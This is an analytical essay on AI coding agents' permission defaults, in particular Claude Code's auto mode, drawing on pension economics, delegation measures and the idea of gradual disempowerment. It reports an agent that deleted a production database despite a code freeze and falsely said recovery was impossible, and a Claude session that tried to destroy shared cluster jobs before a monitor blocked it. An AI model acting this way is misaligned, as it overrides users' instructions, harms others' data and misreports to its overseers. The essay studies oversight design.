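Even a perfect estimate of the default effect wouldn't show which mode users want. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) presents a method for getting closer to an answer and applies it to automatic enrolment in pensions.

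Suppose 30% of users work in auto mode when Manual mode is the default, and 85% do when auto mode is. Out of 100 people, the 30 who leave Manual mode for auto mode would presumably also use auto mode if it were the default, so they prefer auto. The 15 who leave auto mode for Manual mode prefer Manual. The other 55 use whichever mode they start in. If *m* is the share in auto mode under a Manual default and *a* is the share under an auto default, then:

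prefer auto = *m*

prefer Manual = 1 − *a*

follow the default = *a* − *m*

Of the 45 people who choose consistently, 30 (two thirds) prefer auto mode. We can't tell from the behaviour of the other 55 which mode they prefer. The true share of all 100 who prefer auto mode could be anywhere from 30%, if all 55 prefer Manual, to 85%, if they all prefer auto.

Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who follow the default. The simplest is that they have the same preferences as everybody else, in which case 67% of all users prefer auto mode. But people who switch away from the default may know more about the options or feel more strongly about them. Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people who follow the default with consistent choosers who resemble them.

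For example, suppose half of the 100 users are experienced and half are new.

| | Always use auto | Always use Manual | Follow the default | Estimated share who prefer auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 experienced users | 22 | 8 | 20 | 73% |
| 50 new users | 8 | 7 | 35 | 53% |

New users are less likely to choose consistently, and those who do are less likely to prefer auto mode. If users who follow the default have the same preferences as the consistent choosers in their group, the overall share who prefer auto mode falls from 67% to 63%. This adjustment corrects only for differences that the researcher can observe.

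The method also requires the people under each default to be similar. Random assignment would ensure this, but Anthropic's rollout doesn't. It also requires that nobody reject a mode because it is the default. Suppose five of the 100 users distrust the company and always switch away from whatever mode it chooses. The same totals of 30% and 85% would then mean that 25 people prefer auto mode, 10 prefer Manual and 60 follow the default. The share of consistent choosers who prefer auto would be 71%, not 67%.

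This approach also assumes that people who choose the same mode under both defaults choose what is good for them. Someone who always uses auto mode because they overestimate how many dangerous commands it catches would still count as preferring it. Finally, it assumes that the default doesn't change what people want. If a year in auto mode makes someone dislike prompts, there is no single preference to find. This problem would affect records from the first weeks less than records from the first year.

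Applying the method to Claude Code requires the share of users who worked in auto mode before the change and the share who did afterwards. Anthropic's August announcement gives neither, and the October update has no usage data. The share who stayed in auto mode after the switch wouldn't be enough by itself. In the example, 85 of 100 people stay, but only 30 of them have shown that they want to.

Claude Code also has more than two modes, which can make the default's effect look larger than it is. Suppose 20 of the 55 apparent followers switch to bypass mode when Manual mode is the default, but stay in auto mode when they start there. The calculation counts them as passively accepting the default, although they rejected Manual mode. Counting everyone who has stopped approving actions personally gives 50% under the Manual default and 85% under the auto default, so the default changes who approves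 actions for 35 people rather than 55. This could make a considerable difference, because a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode before the change.

### Why the pull-request figure doesn't settle the matter

In its August announcement, Anthropic reported that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs". The company didn't explain there which users or periods it compared, and auto mode was still optional when it collected the data, so the figure doesn't establish that auto mode caused the increase. If auto mode did cause it, the new default could raise output considerably.

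Developers who get more done may have been more likely to try auto mode. Suppose 20 of 100 developers complete 15 pull requests a month and the other 80 complete ten, whichever mode they use. If all 20 of the more productive developers and 20 of the others adopt auto mode, the adopters average 12.5 pull requests and everyone else averages ten, a 25% difference even though auto mode had no effect.

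If Anthropic compared the same developers before and after they adopted auto mode, differences between people would matter less, but the timing of adoption could still bias the result. Developers may turn on auto mode when they start a big project or when a better model comes out, and either could raise their output. The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of work, because an agent that can open them without waiting for approval may split the same change into several smaller ones.

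The rollout could give a better estimate, because the new default switched people who hadn't asked for auto mode. Suppose it raised the share of developers using auto mode from 30% to 85%, and average output across all the developers rose by 5.5% more than in a comparable group whose default hadn't changed. If everyone started with the same output and the default affected it only through the choice of mode, the 55% who switched produced 10% more on average (5.5 ÷ 0.55). That estimate would apply to people who follow the default. The early adopters probably had more to gain, since they chose auto mode themselves, often because prompts were slowing them down.

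## From individual settings to total delegation

A new default could change who approves actions for half of a product's users without increasing the amount of work agents do. That amount grows only if people respond by giving agents longer tasks or running more agents at once.

### How to measure the total

Each part of delegation needs its own measure. The number of actions that agents complete in a month could measure execution, and the number that a person approved or rejected before they ran could measure decisions. Task size could be measured by how long a competent person would need to do the work, or by what the work would cost. Anthropic used cost in its June report on expertise, where a model estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, with the estimates calibrated against real job postings.

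All of these measures can mislead. An agent that writes one script to rename 50 files completes fewer actions than one that renames each file separately. A count of decisions includes prompts that users approved without reading. The freelance prices are coarse, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare tasks over time.

Total delegation can also change while averages stay the same. In early 2026, the number of Claude Code users doubled in about six weeks while the typical turn stayed about the same length, so agents were probably doing far more work. A complete total would also have to include unattended runs. Anthropic left these out of its June report but acknowledged that they are a substantial share of activity.

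### A thousand sessions in each mode

Suppose users run 1,000 sessions, each doing work that would take a person half an hour. In each session, the agent attempts 100 actions that would need approval in Manual mode. In that mode, users answer all 100,000 approval requests and approve 97% of them, the rate Anthropic reported in August, so 97,000 actions run.

Suppose all the sessions move to auto mode and the tasks stay the same. If the second model blocks 1% of requests, about the rate at which Codex's reviewing model rejects them, 99,000 actions run without the user. The user decides on about 430 others if three in seven blocks end with the agent asking the user, as in OpenAI's illustration.

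| | Actions that run | Requests a person decides on | Work handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | 97,000 | 100,000 | 500 hours |
| Auto mode, same tasks | 99,000 | 430 | 500 hours |
| Auto mode, tasks 50% longer | 148,500 | 640 | 750 hours |
| Auto mode, tasks 50% longer and twice as many sessions | 297,000 | 1,290 | 1,500 hours |

The change of mode raises the number of actions by 2% and removes more than 99% of a person's decisions. In general, if *N* is the number of sessions, *R* the requests in each, *p* the share that run and *h* the share a person decides on, then:

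actions that run = *N* × *R* × *p*

decisions by a person = *N* × *R* × *h*

If users already approve 97% of requests, the new mode can raise *p* by at most 3.1%, even if it blocks nothing. Any larger increase in total delegation has to come from *N* or *R*. The effect on *p* may be even smaller, because an agent whose request is rejected often reaches the same goal another way.

OpenAI's illustration, which Trębacz and colleagues based on internal use of Codex, gives a similar result. With the reviewing model, 9,993 of the 10,000 actions ran. If people had answered the 720 requests that needed review and approved 97%, about 9,978 would have run. With the model, about 15 more actions ran, and the number of requests that reached a person fell from 720 to three.

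### Longer tasks and more sessions

Prompts take up attention, which limits how many agents a person can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from research on organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. They argue that designers of agent systems need to know how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

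Suppose a developer has two hours a day to supervise agent sessions, and each session has 100 permission prompts that take ten seconds each, or about 17 minutes in total. If checking the finished work takes another 15 minutes, the developer can supervise just under four sessions a day. Without the prompts, the developer can supervise eight, and cutting each check to five minutes raises that to 24. Once the prompts are gone, how carefully people check the results may affect total delegation more than the permission mode does.

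For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three Anthropic customers. One engineer, Kai Zhou of the self-driving technology company Nuro, usually has three or four sessions open in auto mode and checks in when needed. One night, an agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. In Manual mode, it would have stopped at the first permission prompt and waited for him.

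Zhou believes only auto mode makes long unattended runs possible. Bypass mode would have allowed them too, but Nuro considered it too dangerous. Zhou had already started building a substitute, which sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person over Slack. He wanted such runs before Anthropic offered a mode suited to them, so his case is evidence about the effect of making auto mode available, not about the default. These are also success stories that Anthropic chose to publish.

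Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This doesn't necessarily mean that tasks have become longer. If an agent used to stop for approval every minute during a nine-minute job and now finishes it without stopping, the time between interruptions is nine times longer even though the job is the same.

Data on Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence that the total can grow. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. An employee who ran one session at a time during working hours could not exceed a ratio of one, so much of this work must have happened in parallel or while nobody was at the keyboard. A Chinese news account of the study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*,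 says that the figure excludes fully autonomous agents and that, with those included, agents' hours first passed employees' hours in March 2026.

Anthropic offered auto mode to customers that month and makes it the default for its own staff, so the mode may have contributed. But the staff also had access to the company's newest models and strong reasons to use them. Without a similar company that kept Manual mode to compare with, nobody can tell how much of the sixfold ratio comes from the permission setting.

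Tasks have probably become harder too. In Anthropic's June report, the estimated value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Almost all of that period preceded auto mode, and Manual mode was the default throughout. Users evidently handed over increasingly valuable work under that default, though they might have done so faster under a different one.

### What offsets the growth

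Even where auto mode is the default, agents spend a lot of time waiting for people. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study by Wilmers and colleagues, puts the waiting at about 80% of interactive session time. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead describes the 80% as a share of session delays, which could be a small part of a session. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) at least roughly supports the first reading, reporting that agents spend more time waiting for human input than working.

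If so, removing approval prompts leaves another bottleneck, because people still have to give agents instructions, answer their questions and look at the results. Hochstein also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so a company may be content to let it wait.

Some users return to closer supervision for particular jobs. Zhou switches out of auto mode when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, and checks each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto switches to acceptEdits mode for work on live infrastructure and verifies the agent's actions by hand. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three require a person's decision where a mistake could affect others or be hard to undo,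 so counting their decisions would understate how much control they keep.

Experienced users also interrupt agents more often, and agents stop on their own more often when the work is hard. Anthropic found in February that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But on Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, 67% of actions on highly complex tasks had some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

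Reviewing an agent's work afterward could replace many of the decisions users no longer make. According to Anthropic, agents in auto mode at Adobe build and check web pages, and engineers receive finished pull requests. Reviewing these may be a better use of the engineers' time than answering permission prompts. Work by John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found that grouping tasks, with human input at the start and end, was most efficient, according to MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy. But a later review can't stop an agent from sending an email or deleting a database.

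It also takes time that people may not have. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor agents, and such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of their work, according to the Korean summary. The summary also reports that agents' code was later deleted or reverted as often as people's code. That is mildly reassuring, although people revert only the mistakes they notice.

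### Who makes the judgement calls

Many people would accept losing control over individual commands if they still made the decisions that matter. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether experts still make those decisions when they work with an agent. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to use Claude Code to estimate how an advisory programme affected the farms in a fictional cooperative, and to recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

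The analysis required four choices between defensible options, such as whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The researchers told the agent to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data were clearly against it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips.

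On the four analytical choices, participants went with the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its view had made no difference. If each choice either followed the agent or was fixed in advance, and fixed choices matched the agent's view half the time by chance, then 72% of choices followed the agent and 28% were fixed. The effect of the agent's view on the final recommendation was less certain, at 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, though, the agent's assigned views alone predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

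Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

This casts doubt on Anthropic's June estimate that users make about 70% of planning decisions. The estimate relies on transcripts, which may show a user choosing an approach that the agent had argued for. If the agent's view settled 72% of the decisions credited to users, their own share would be about 20% (0.70 × 0.28). The true share is higher, because users make many planning decisions in their first instruction, before the agent has said anything, but it could still be well below 70%.

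The trial has limits. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The cooperative was fictional, so a poor recommendation hurt nobody. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. A well-prepared colleague might also have persuaded many of the same people.

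Permission prompts would have done little to prevent this. A prompt to run an analysis script shows a command, but the choice between yield per hectare and yield per dollar is inside the script. A user could approve every action in Manual mode and still leave the analytical choices to the agent. Auto mode could make the problem worse by discouraging clarifying questions, but the trial didn't compare modes. Turner suggests writing standing instructions that make the agent state such choices and explain why an analyst might decide differently.

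### How a few decisions reach many people

One administrative decision at Garner Health set the default for all 550 employees. If the default effect there were 20 percentage points, the decision would have changed the mode of about 110 people. Many of the employees aren't programmers, and may be less likely than programmers to change a starting mode.

The mode was also part of a larger reorganisation. Garner encourages employees to spend about two hours a week automating repeatable parts of their jobs. Its engineers follow a standard process in which an agent researches a task, challenges its own assumptions and then writes the code. Magnussen says this process is "really only possible because of auto mode". An employee at such a company who prefers Manual mode can switch to it but would struggle to work the way colleagues expect.

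Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Managers who redesign jobs this way decide how large the delegated tasks are, and the permission mode follows from the design. These managers could easily affect total delegation more than the default setting does.

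Agent developers' choices of default settings affect even more people. In a product with a million users, a default effect of one percentage point changes which permission mode 10,000 people use. One company's reviewing model then applies similar rules to all their agents' actions, so it can make the same mistake for many users.

Suppose 1,000 developers install the same compromised package, and each developer's agent proposes the same harmful command. If people catch it as often as Anthropic's testers did, about 136 will block it, and some of them may warn everyone else. If a second model reviews the commands instead, it will probably block most of them or let most of them run, depending on whether it recognises the danger. The model may prevent much more harm on average, but its failures are more likely to affect many developers at once. Its decisions wouldn't be perfectly uniform, since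 Claude Code's reviewer gave different answers when researchers resubmitted the same actions.

### Competition between products

Competition could push companies to loosen their default permissions even if they would prefer stricter ones. An agent that keeps stopping looks slow beside one that doesn't, and a programmer can try a rival in minutes. If users move to the product that interrupts them least, every company has a reason to interrupt less. Anthropic advertises longer times between interruptions and more pull requests, which suggests it expects both to attract customers.

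The dates on which the two largest products changed give limited support to this account.

| Date in 2026 | Product | Change | Starting permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Claude Code | Auto mode as an optional preview | Unchanged |
| Late April | Codex | Auto-review as an option | Unchanged |
| 7 August | Codex | A launch flag that turns on Auto-review | Unchanged |
| 14 August | Claude Code | Auto mode as the default on three plans | Looser |
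| Late August | Codex | The `--full-auto` flag removed | Unchanged |
| 28 September | Claude Code | Auto mode as the default on every plan | Looser |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's options have converged, as both companies began offering a reviewing model within about a month of each other. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, but both also cite the problem of users tiring of prompts. OpenAI released the new Codex flag on the day Anthropic announced its change of default, so the flag is very unlikely to have been a response to that change.

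The defaults haven't clearly followed. OpenAI's desktop app still asked for approval by default in September. According to Vaughan, around the time OpenAI removed `--full-auto`, it also made Codex's sandbox fail closed on Linux and Windows, meaning the sandbox blocks access to forbidden locations when it can't enforce a restriction properly. OpenAI would have been less likely to do this a few weeks after its main rival's announcement if it had been under strong pressure to loosen its product.

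In March, OpenAI was already describing Codex defaults that let the agent write to the project folder, whereas Claude Code's Manual mode asked before each edit. Anthropic may therefore have been catching up with Codex, and its new default then went further than Codex's.

Competition also rewards safety to some extent. Nuro wanted fewer prompts but wouldn't accept bypass mode, and Anthropic paid for an outside test comparing its products' resistance to attacks with that of OpenAI's. Customers like Nuro push companies towards a mode with few interruptions and some review. If OpenAI makes Auto-review its default in the coming months, that alone won't prove competition forced the change, because Trębacz and colleagues were already calling it "a safer default" in April. The evidence would be stronger if a company loosened its default soon after a rival did, despite unfavorable results from its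 own safety tests.

### Gradual disempowerment

The total amount of delegation could matter even if every user is happy with their own setting. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over society through many small steps, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people and companies gain by handing work to AI systems that do it better or more cheaply, and risk falling behind if they refuse. In their view, economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, make decisions and take part. As that need shrinks, people have less power to influence these institutions or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could end in an existential catastrophe, and that preventing it would require international coordination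 and extensive regulation.

Permission settings fit the first part of the argument well. A user who has stopped reading prompts is probably safer in auto mode, and a company whose engineers waste hours on approvals is sensible to adopt it. Yet in the example of 1,000 sessions, such choices remove more than 99,000 occasions on which a person could have said no, even though no user decides that people in general should have less say over what agents do.

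The connection to the rest of the argument is weaker. Approving a test run gives a developer almost no influence over society, so losing that decision matters little. The argument applies more strongly to decisions about what agents should work on, and to people's ability to understand and correct the results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that oversight requires. If this is right, people who review agents' work after the fact will gradually become worse at it. The paper is a position paper based on research into earlier automation, so it doesn't measure how quickly this happens to users of coding agents.

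*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* take for granted that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalls, people may keep enough of the work and enough influence for the process to stop.

An individual can change a permission setting back, but this becomes harder over time as the delegated work grows. A developer who now runs eight sessions a day with 100 requests each would face 800 prompts a day on returning to Manual mode. At ten seconds each, answering them would take two hours and 13 minutes, more than the two hours set aside for all supervision. The developer would have to delegate less work, and a company like Garner would also have to redesign its engineering process.

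Another reply is that most agent actions are routine. In Anthropic's February study of nearly a million actions on its public API, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are approximate because a model classified the actions without seeing the whole of each system. Even if the irreversible share stays small, the number of irreversible actions can grow as agents do more. At 0.8%, the 97,000 actions in Manual mode would include about 780 irreversible ones, each of which a person would have had a chance to stop. The 297,000 actions in the largest auto mode case would include about 2,380.

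The most persuasive reply is that capability and cost drive delegation far more than defaults do. Anthropic's forecast of trends for 2026 cites research in which developers used AI in about 60% of their work but could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of tasks. The work itself therefore requires much of the human involvement, and a looser permission mode wouldn't change that.

As models improved, Anthropic's staff delegated more even without auto mode. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of the company's research, reports that between February and August 2025, the longest chain of actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, and the number of human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Task complexity also rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. These changes came at least seven months before Anthropic released auto mode to customers. However, staff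 at an AI company may change a default setting sooner than other people, so a Manual default could have held back ordinary users for longer.

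## How a default should be chosen, and by whom

Someone has to choose the permission mode an agent starts in, even though capability and cost may affect delegation more than defaults do. Economists have studied the same problem in pensions, where they judge a default by how well off it leaves people. Their standards for judging this can lead to different permission modes, and most count only the user's interests, although an agent's mistakes can also hurt people who never used it.

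### What the economists' standards recommend

One standard is to make the default the mode that most users would choose if they understood the options. This is easy to defend but hard to apply, because it requires knowing what people would choose with knowledge they lack.

A more practical standard is to pick the default that the fewest people change, which a company can work out from its usage records. *Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) traces this rule to a 2003 paper by Thaler and Sunstein, who justified it only informally. Economists have also found conditions in which it is better to choose a default that most people reject.

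Suppose that, of 100 users, 55 would choose auto mode if fully informed, 30 would choose Manual mode and 15 would choose bypass mode. Suppose also that only some users who start in the wrong mode leave it. In Manual mode, 80% of them leave, because the prompts keep reminding them. In auto mode 40% leave, and in bypass mode only 20%, because nothing reminds them until something goes wrong.

| Default | Would choose it | Switch to the mode they prefer | Stay in a mode they wouldn't choose |
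|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 30 | 56 | 14 |
| Auto | 55 | 18 | 27 |
| Bypass | 15 | 17 | 68 |

Most informed users want auto mode. A bypass default leads the fewest people to switch, even though 68 of the 100 would prefer another mode. A manual default leaves the fewest people in the wrong mode because it annoys them into switching, but 56 people have to make that effort.

Although the numbers are invented, the problem with counting how many users switch away from a mode is real. People rarely leave a mode that never interrupts them, so a company that treats a low switching rate as approval will tend to choose the mode that interrupts users least.

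Whether people are better off keeping a default also depends on how accurately they judge the effort of switching. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell start with settings that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a television. If switching takes effort *k*, anyone who would gain less than *k* from a different setting should stay. Among the users who should stay, those whose ideal brightness is the default lose nothing, those at the edge of the group lose *k*, and the average loss is about *k*/3. By staying, the average user in this group therefore saves *k* in effort and loses about *k*/3 from having a less suitable setting.

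Some users exaggerate the cost of switching, and so put up with settings that are further from their ideal. If they act as though switching costs 1/*β* times what it really does, then:

average gain from keeping the default = *k* × (1 − 1/(3*β*))

A user who judges correctly how hard switching is (*β* = 1) gains two thirds of *k*, while one who acts as though it were four times as hard (*β* = 1/4) loses a third of *k*. When *β* is below 1/3, the best default is the one that leads the most people to choose for themselves.

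Bernheim and Mueller Gastell find that, for a short list of distinct options such as permission modes, this reversal disappears when switching costs are very small, because nearly everyone who wants another option switches. But some users never consider the setting, however easy it is to change. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users in their search-engine experiment never did. Making the switch easier therefore doesn't restore the case for counting how many users leave the default.

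Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, found that virtually any pension contribution rate could be the best default, depending on why people keep defaults and which of their choices count as evidence of their welfare. But in their simulations, choosing the default that the fewest people left did little harm even when another default was better. That is reassuring for pensions, where employees can overlook one contribution rate about as easily as another. The rule is riskier for permission modes, because users see reminders of some modes much more often than others.

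### When users should have to choose

The remaining standard is active choice, in which the user must pick a mode before continuing. The best evidence for it comes from *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009), a study of a large American financial company that initially required new employees to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join its pension plan. In November 1997, the company replaced its paper forms with a telephone line and stopped requiring an answer. It made the change for convenience and didn't expect it to affect saving.

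Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher when employees had to say whether they wanted to join the plan than when they stayed out unless they called. Three months after joining the company, employees who had to choose were saving about as much as later recruits would after 30 months. The first group was hired in the first seven months of 1997 and the second in the same months of 1998, and the two were similar in age, sex and income. The company also made the plan more attractive in 1997, which should have raised enrolment in the later group, so the true effect may be larger. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of requiring an answer from that of replacing paper forms with a telephone system.

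Carroll and colleagues conclude that active choice works best when people have widely different needs and tend to procrastinate, but that a default works better when they understand the decision poorly. Developers differ widely in how much autonomy they give agents, but a new user can't know how often a reviewing model misses a dangerous command. It might be better to ask users to choose after a few weeks, once they have worked in both Manual and auto mode. In the search experiment, almost nobody picked Bing at the start, but a third of those who had switched to it for two weeks kept it.

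In another paper on pensions, Goldin and Reck estimate when a planner should push people to choose for themselves. Employees behave as though leaving the default cost them roughly $2,000. If less than 6% to 9% of that (about $120 to $180) is a real cost to them, the planner should promote active choice. Otherwise, the planner should set the default that the fewest people would leave. Leaving auto mode takes only a keypress, which favours active choice, but working out whether a second model is safe enough for one's project takes real effort, which favours a default.

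Active choice still needs a default, because some people won't answer. About 5% of employees never returned the pension form, and the company treated them as having declined, although it didn't publicise this. In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement in their platform for scientists. A guided tour asks each user whether the platform may record the text of their conversations with the agent, with neither answer preselected. The tour keeps asking until the user replies, and the platform records nothing meanwhile. The equivalent for permissions would be to keep a new user in Manual mode until they choose.

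A menu of modes could also make bypass mode more popular. Claude Code users currently have to enable it in advance and accept a warning. Listing it beside the other two modes would make it look like a normal way to work.

### When other people bear the harm

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin described it publicly as it unfolded, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it unacceptable.

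The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. No permission setting enforced it, and the agent could run commands against the live database without an approval prompt. After the incident, Masad announced automatic separation of development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan but not carry it out. Replit had neither at the time. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

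Lemkin wanted to keep control and said so, but none of the available settings would have let him, so choosing a different one as the default wouldn't have helped much.

The executives listed in the database had even less say. Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality. Suppose using bypass mode instead of auto mode saves a developer $10 of time a day, but causes an average of $4 a day in extra damage to the developer's own work and $20 a day in damage to customers. The developer gains $6 a day, but the developer and customers together lose $14. Giving the developer better information or requiring them to choose a mode wouldn't change their choice, because bypass mode is better for them.

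Bernheim and Mueller Gastell find that when people's choices affect others, the best default differs from the one that suits most users, and the difference grows with the size of the effect. But a stricter default changes the behaviour only of people who keep it. A developer who gains $6 every day from bypass mode has good reason to switch to it. Preventing that would take a charge of more than $6 a day for using the mode, or a limit that the developer can't change.

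*Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) models a regulator who sets default contract terms and limits which other terms the two parties can agree on. Even with both powers, the regulator can fully correct for harm to outsiders only under narrow conditions. Managed settings give a company's administrator the same two powers over permission modes.

Auto mode already protects other people to some extent. Anthropic describes an internal auto mode session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. Claude also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The second model flagged the commands before they ran. This is the company's own account of a success, but it shows why more than the user's preferences should count, because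 jobs on a shared cluster may belong to colleagues.

### What Anthropic and its critics propose

Anthropic compared auto mode with Manual mode as people actually use it, asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". It concluded that auto mode was, on every measure tested. If most users barely read the prompts, a default that relies on them to do so gives them little real protection. The argument is strong for those users, who are probably the majority.

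The company also says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The two positions are consistent, because a default can suit routine work but not high-stakes changes. But the advice works only if users notice that a job has become high-stakes and switch modes or add an ask rule. A user who has seen few prompts for months may not notice. Anthropic could make auto mode request approval for changes to systems that the user or administrator has marked as production.

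Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents often make users choose between answering constant prompts and accepting a reviewing model they can barely inspect or control. If both options are poor, knowing which one users prefer doesn't justify either. They call for permissions that are easy to set, precise in meaning, and enforced by ordinary software instead of a model's judgement.

But nobody has yet built such a system. None of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed fully met all three aims, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The dilemma is also slightly less severe in Claude Code than they suggest, because users can add "ask" and "deny" rules to auto mode. However, those rules help only the people who write them, and in Yan's trial, the participants who wrote rules in advance blocked the least overreach.

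Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Under that ranking, an agent that needs approval while its user is asleep should leave the work unfinished. But the ranking doesn't settle which mode should be the default, because a person who approves every prompt without reading it hardly uses the control they formally have. Supporters of auto mode could argue that users keep more control if the agent interrupts them twice a week and they pay attention both times.

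### What developers stand to gain and lose

A looser default can increase usage. Anthropic tells customers that auto mode lets Claude work longer and that users who adopt it produce more pull requests. Customers who pay per token also pay more when agents run longer.

The order of Anthropic's rollout doesn't fit a simple revenue motive, however. The company first changed the default for subscribers, who pay a fixed fee within usage limits, and stopped charging them for the reviews. API customers, who pay by the token, got the new default about six weeks later because Anthropic wanted to give administrators time to evaluate it. The company could still profit from the change for subscribers, but less directly, since those who reach their limits may buy a larger plan.

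Developers also have reasons to be cautious. After the Replit incident, the company's chief executive had to apologise publicly and promise new safeguards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 55.1% when safeguards constrained risky actions. A company that loses users' trust could therefore end up with less delegation than it would have had under a stricter default.

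Liability may not push companies towards the safer mode. If a user approves a destructive command, the developer can say that the user made the decision, a defence that is weaker when the developer's own model gave the approval. A company worried mainly about lawsuits might therefore keep asking for approval even if it knew few people read the prompts. The incentive would change if the law held developers responsible for mistakes they could expect inattentive users to make.

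The developer also holds most of the evidence. Only Anthropic can see how often its users leave auto mode or how much damage occurs in each mode, and it chooses what to publish. Outsiders can't easily check whether it picked the best default for users, although its incentives don't make its findings wrong.

### Alternatives to one fixed default

A product can avoid some of these trade-offs by having the agent ask only before actions that would have serious consequences or be hard to undo. In the failing-test example, the agent might ask only before pushing to the shared repository, so the developer would see one prompt instead of five.

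Setting defaults by how easily an action can be reversed matches how practitioners already think. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, while 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. Some interviewees cared less about deletion when they had backups, so the researchers recommend that prompts show whether an action can be reversed and how. The main weakness of this approach is that software has to classify each action correctly before the action runs, and a command like `make clean` can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. Users may also not want an action even if it is easy to reverse.

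Another approach is to let the agent work freely inside the project but require it to ask before changing anything outside. Thareja and colleagues made this the default in their platform. They require approval for changes elsewhere in the user's home folder so that an agent can't loosen its own permissions unnoticed. They distinguish three levels of autonomy: assist, approve and autopilot. The default is approve, and they haven't yet moved any type of action to autopilot.

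Their evidence comes from case studies, including the reconstruction of a black hole image. These show that the controls work as designed, but not how many mistakes the controls prevent or how users would behave under another default. The boundary can also be in the wrong place. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, and a rule based on folders would have allowed every edit.

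An agent can stop at checkpoints within a task instead of asking about particular actions. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as booking travel. Seven disliked being able to confirm the result only at the end, since an early mistake could ruin everything after it. The researchers then built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected time for the whole task, including the time to find and correct mistakes and redo the affected work.

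A simplified example shows the trade-off between checking and redoing work. Suppose a task has 30 steps and each check takes as long as two steps. When a check reveals a mistake, the agent has to redo everything from the mistake up to the check, and gets it right the second time. The table gives the expected time lost to both, measured in steps.

| Share of steps that go wrong | Check at the end | Check halfway and at the end | Check every step |
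|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.6 | 10.3 | 60.9 |
| 0.3% | 3.4 | 4.7 | 60.1 |

One extra check saves time with the less reliable agent but wastes time with the more reliable one, so the best schedule of checks changes as models improve.

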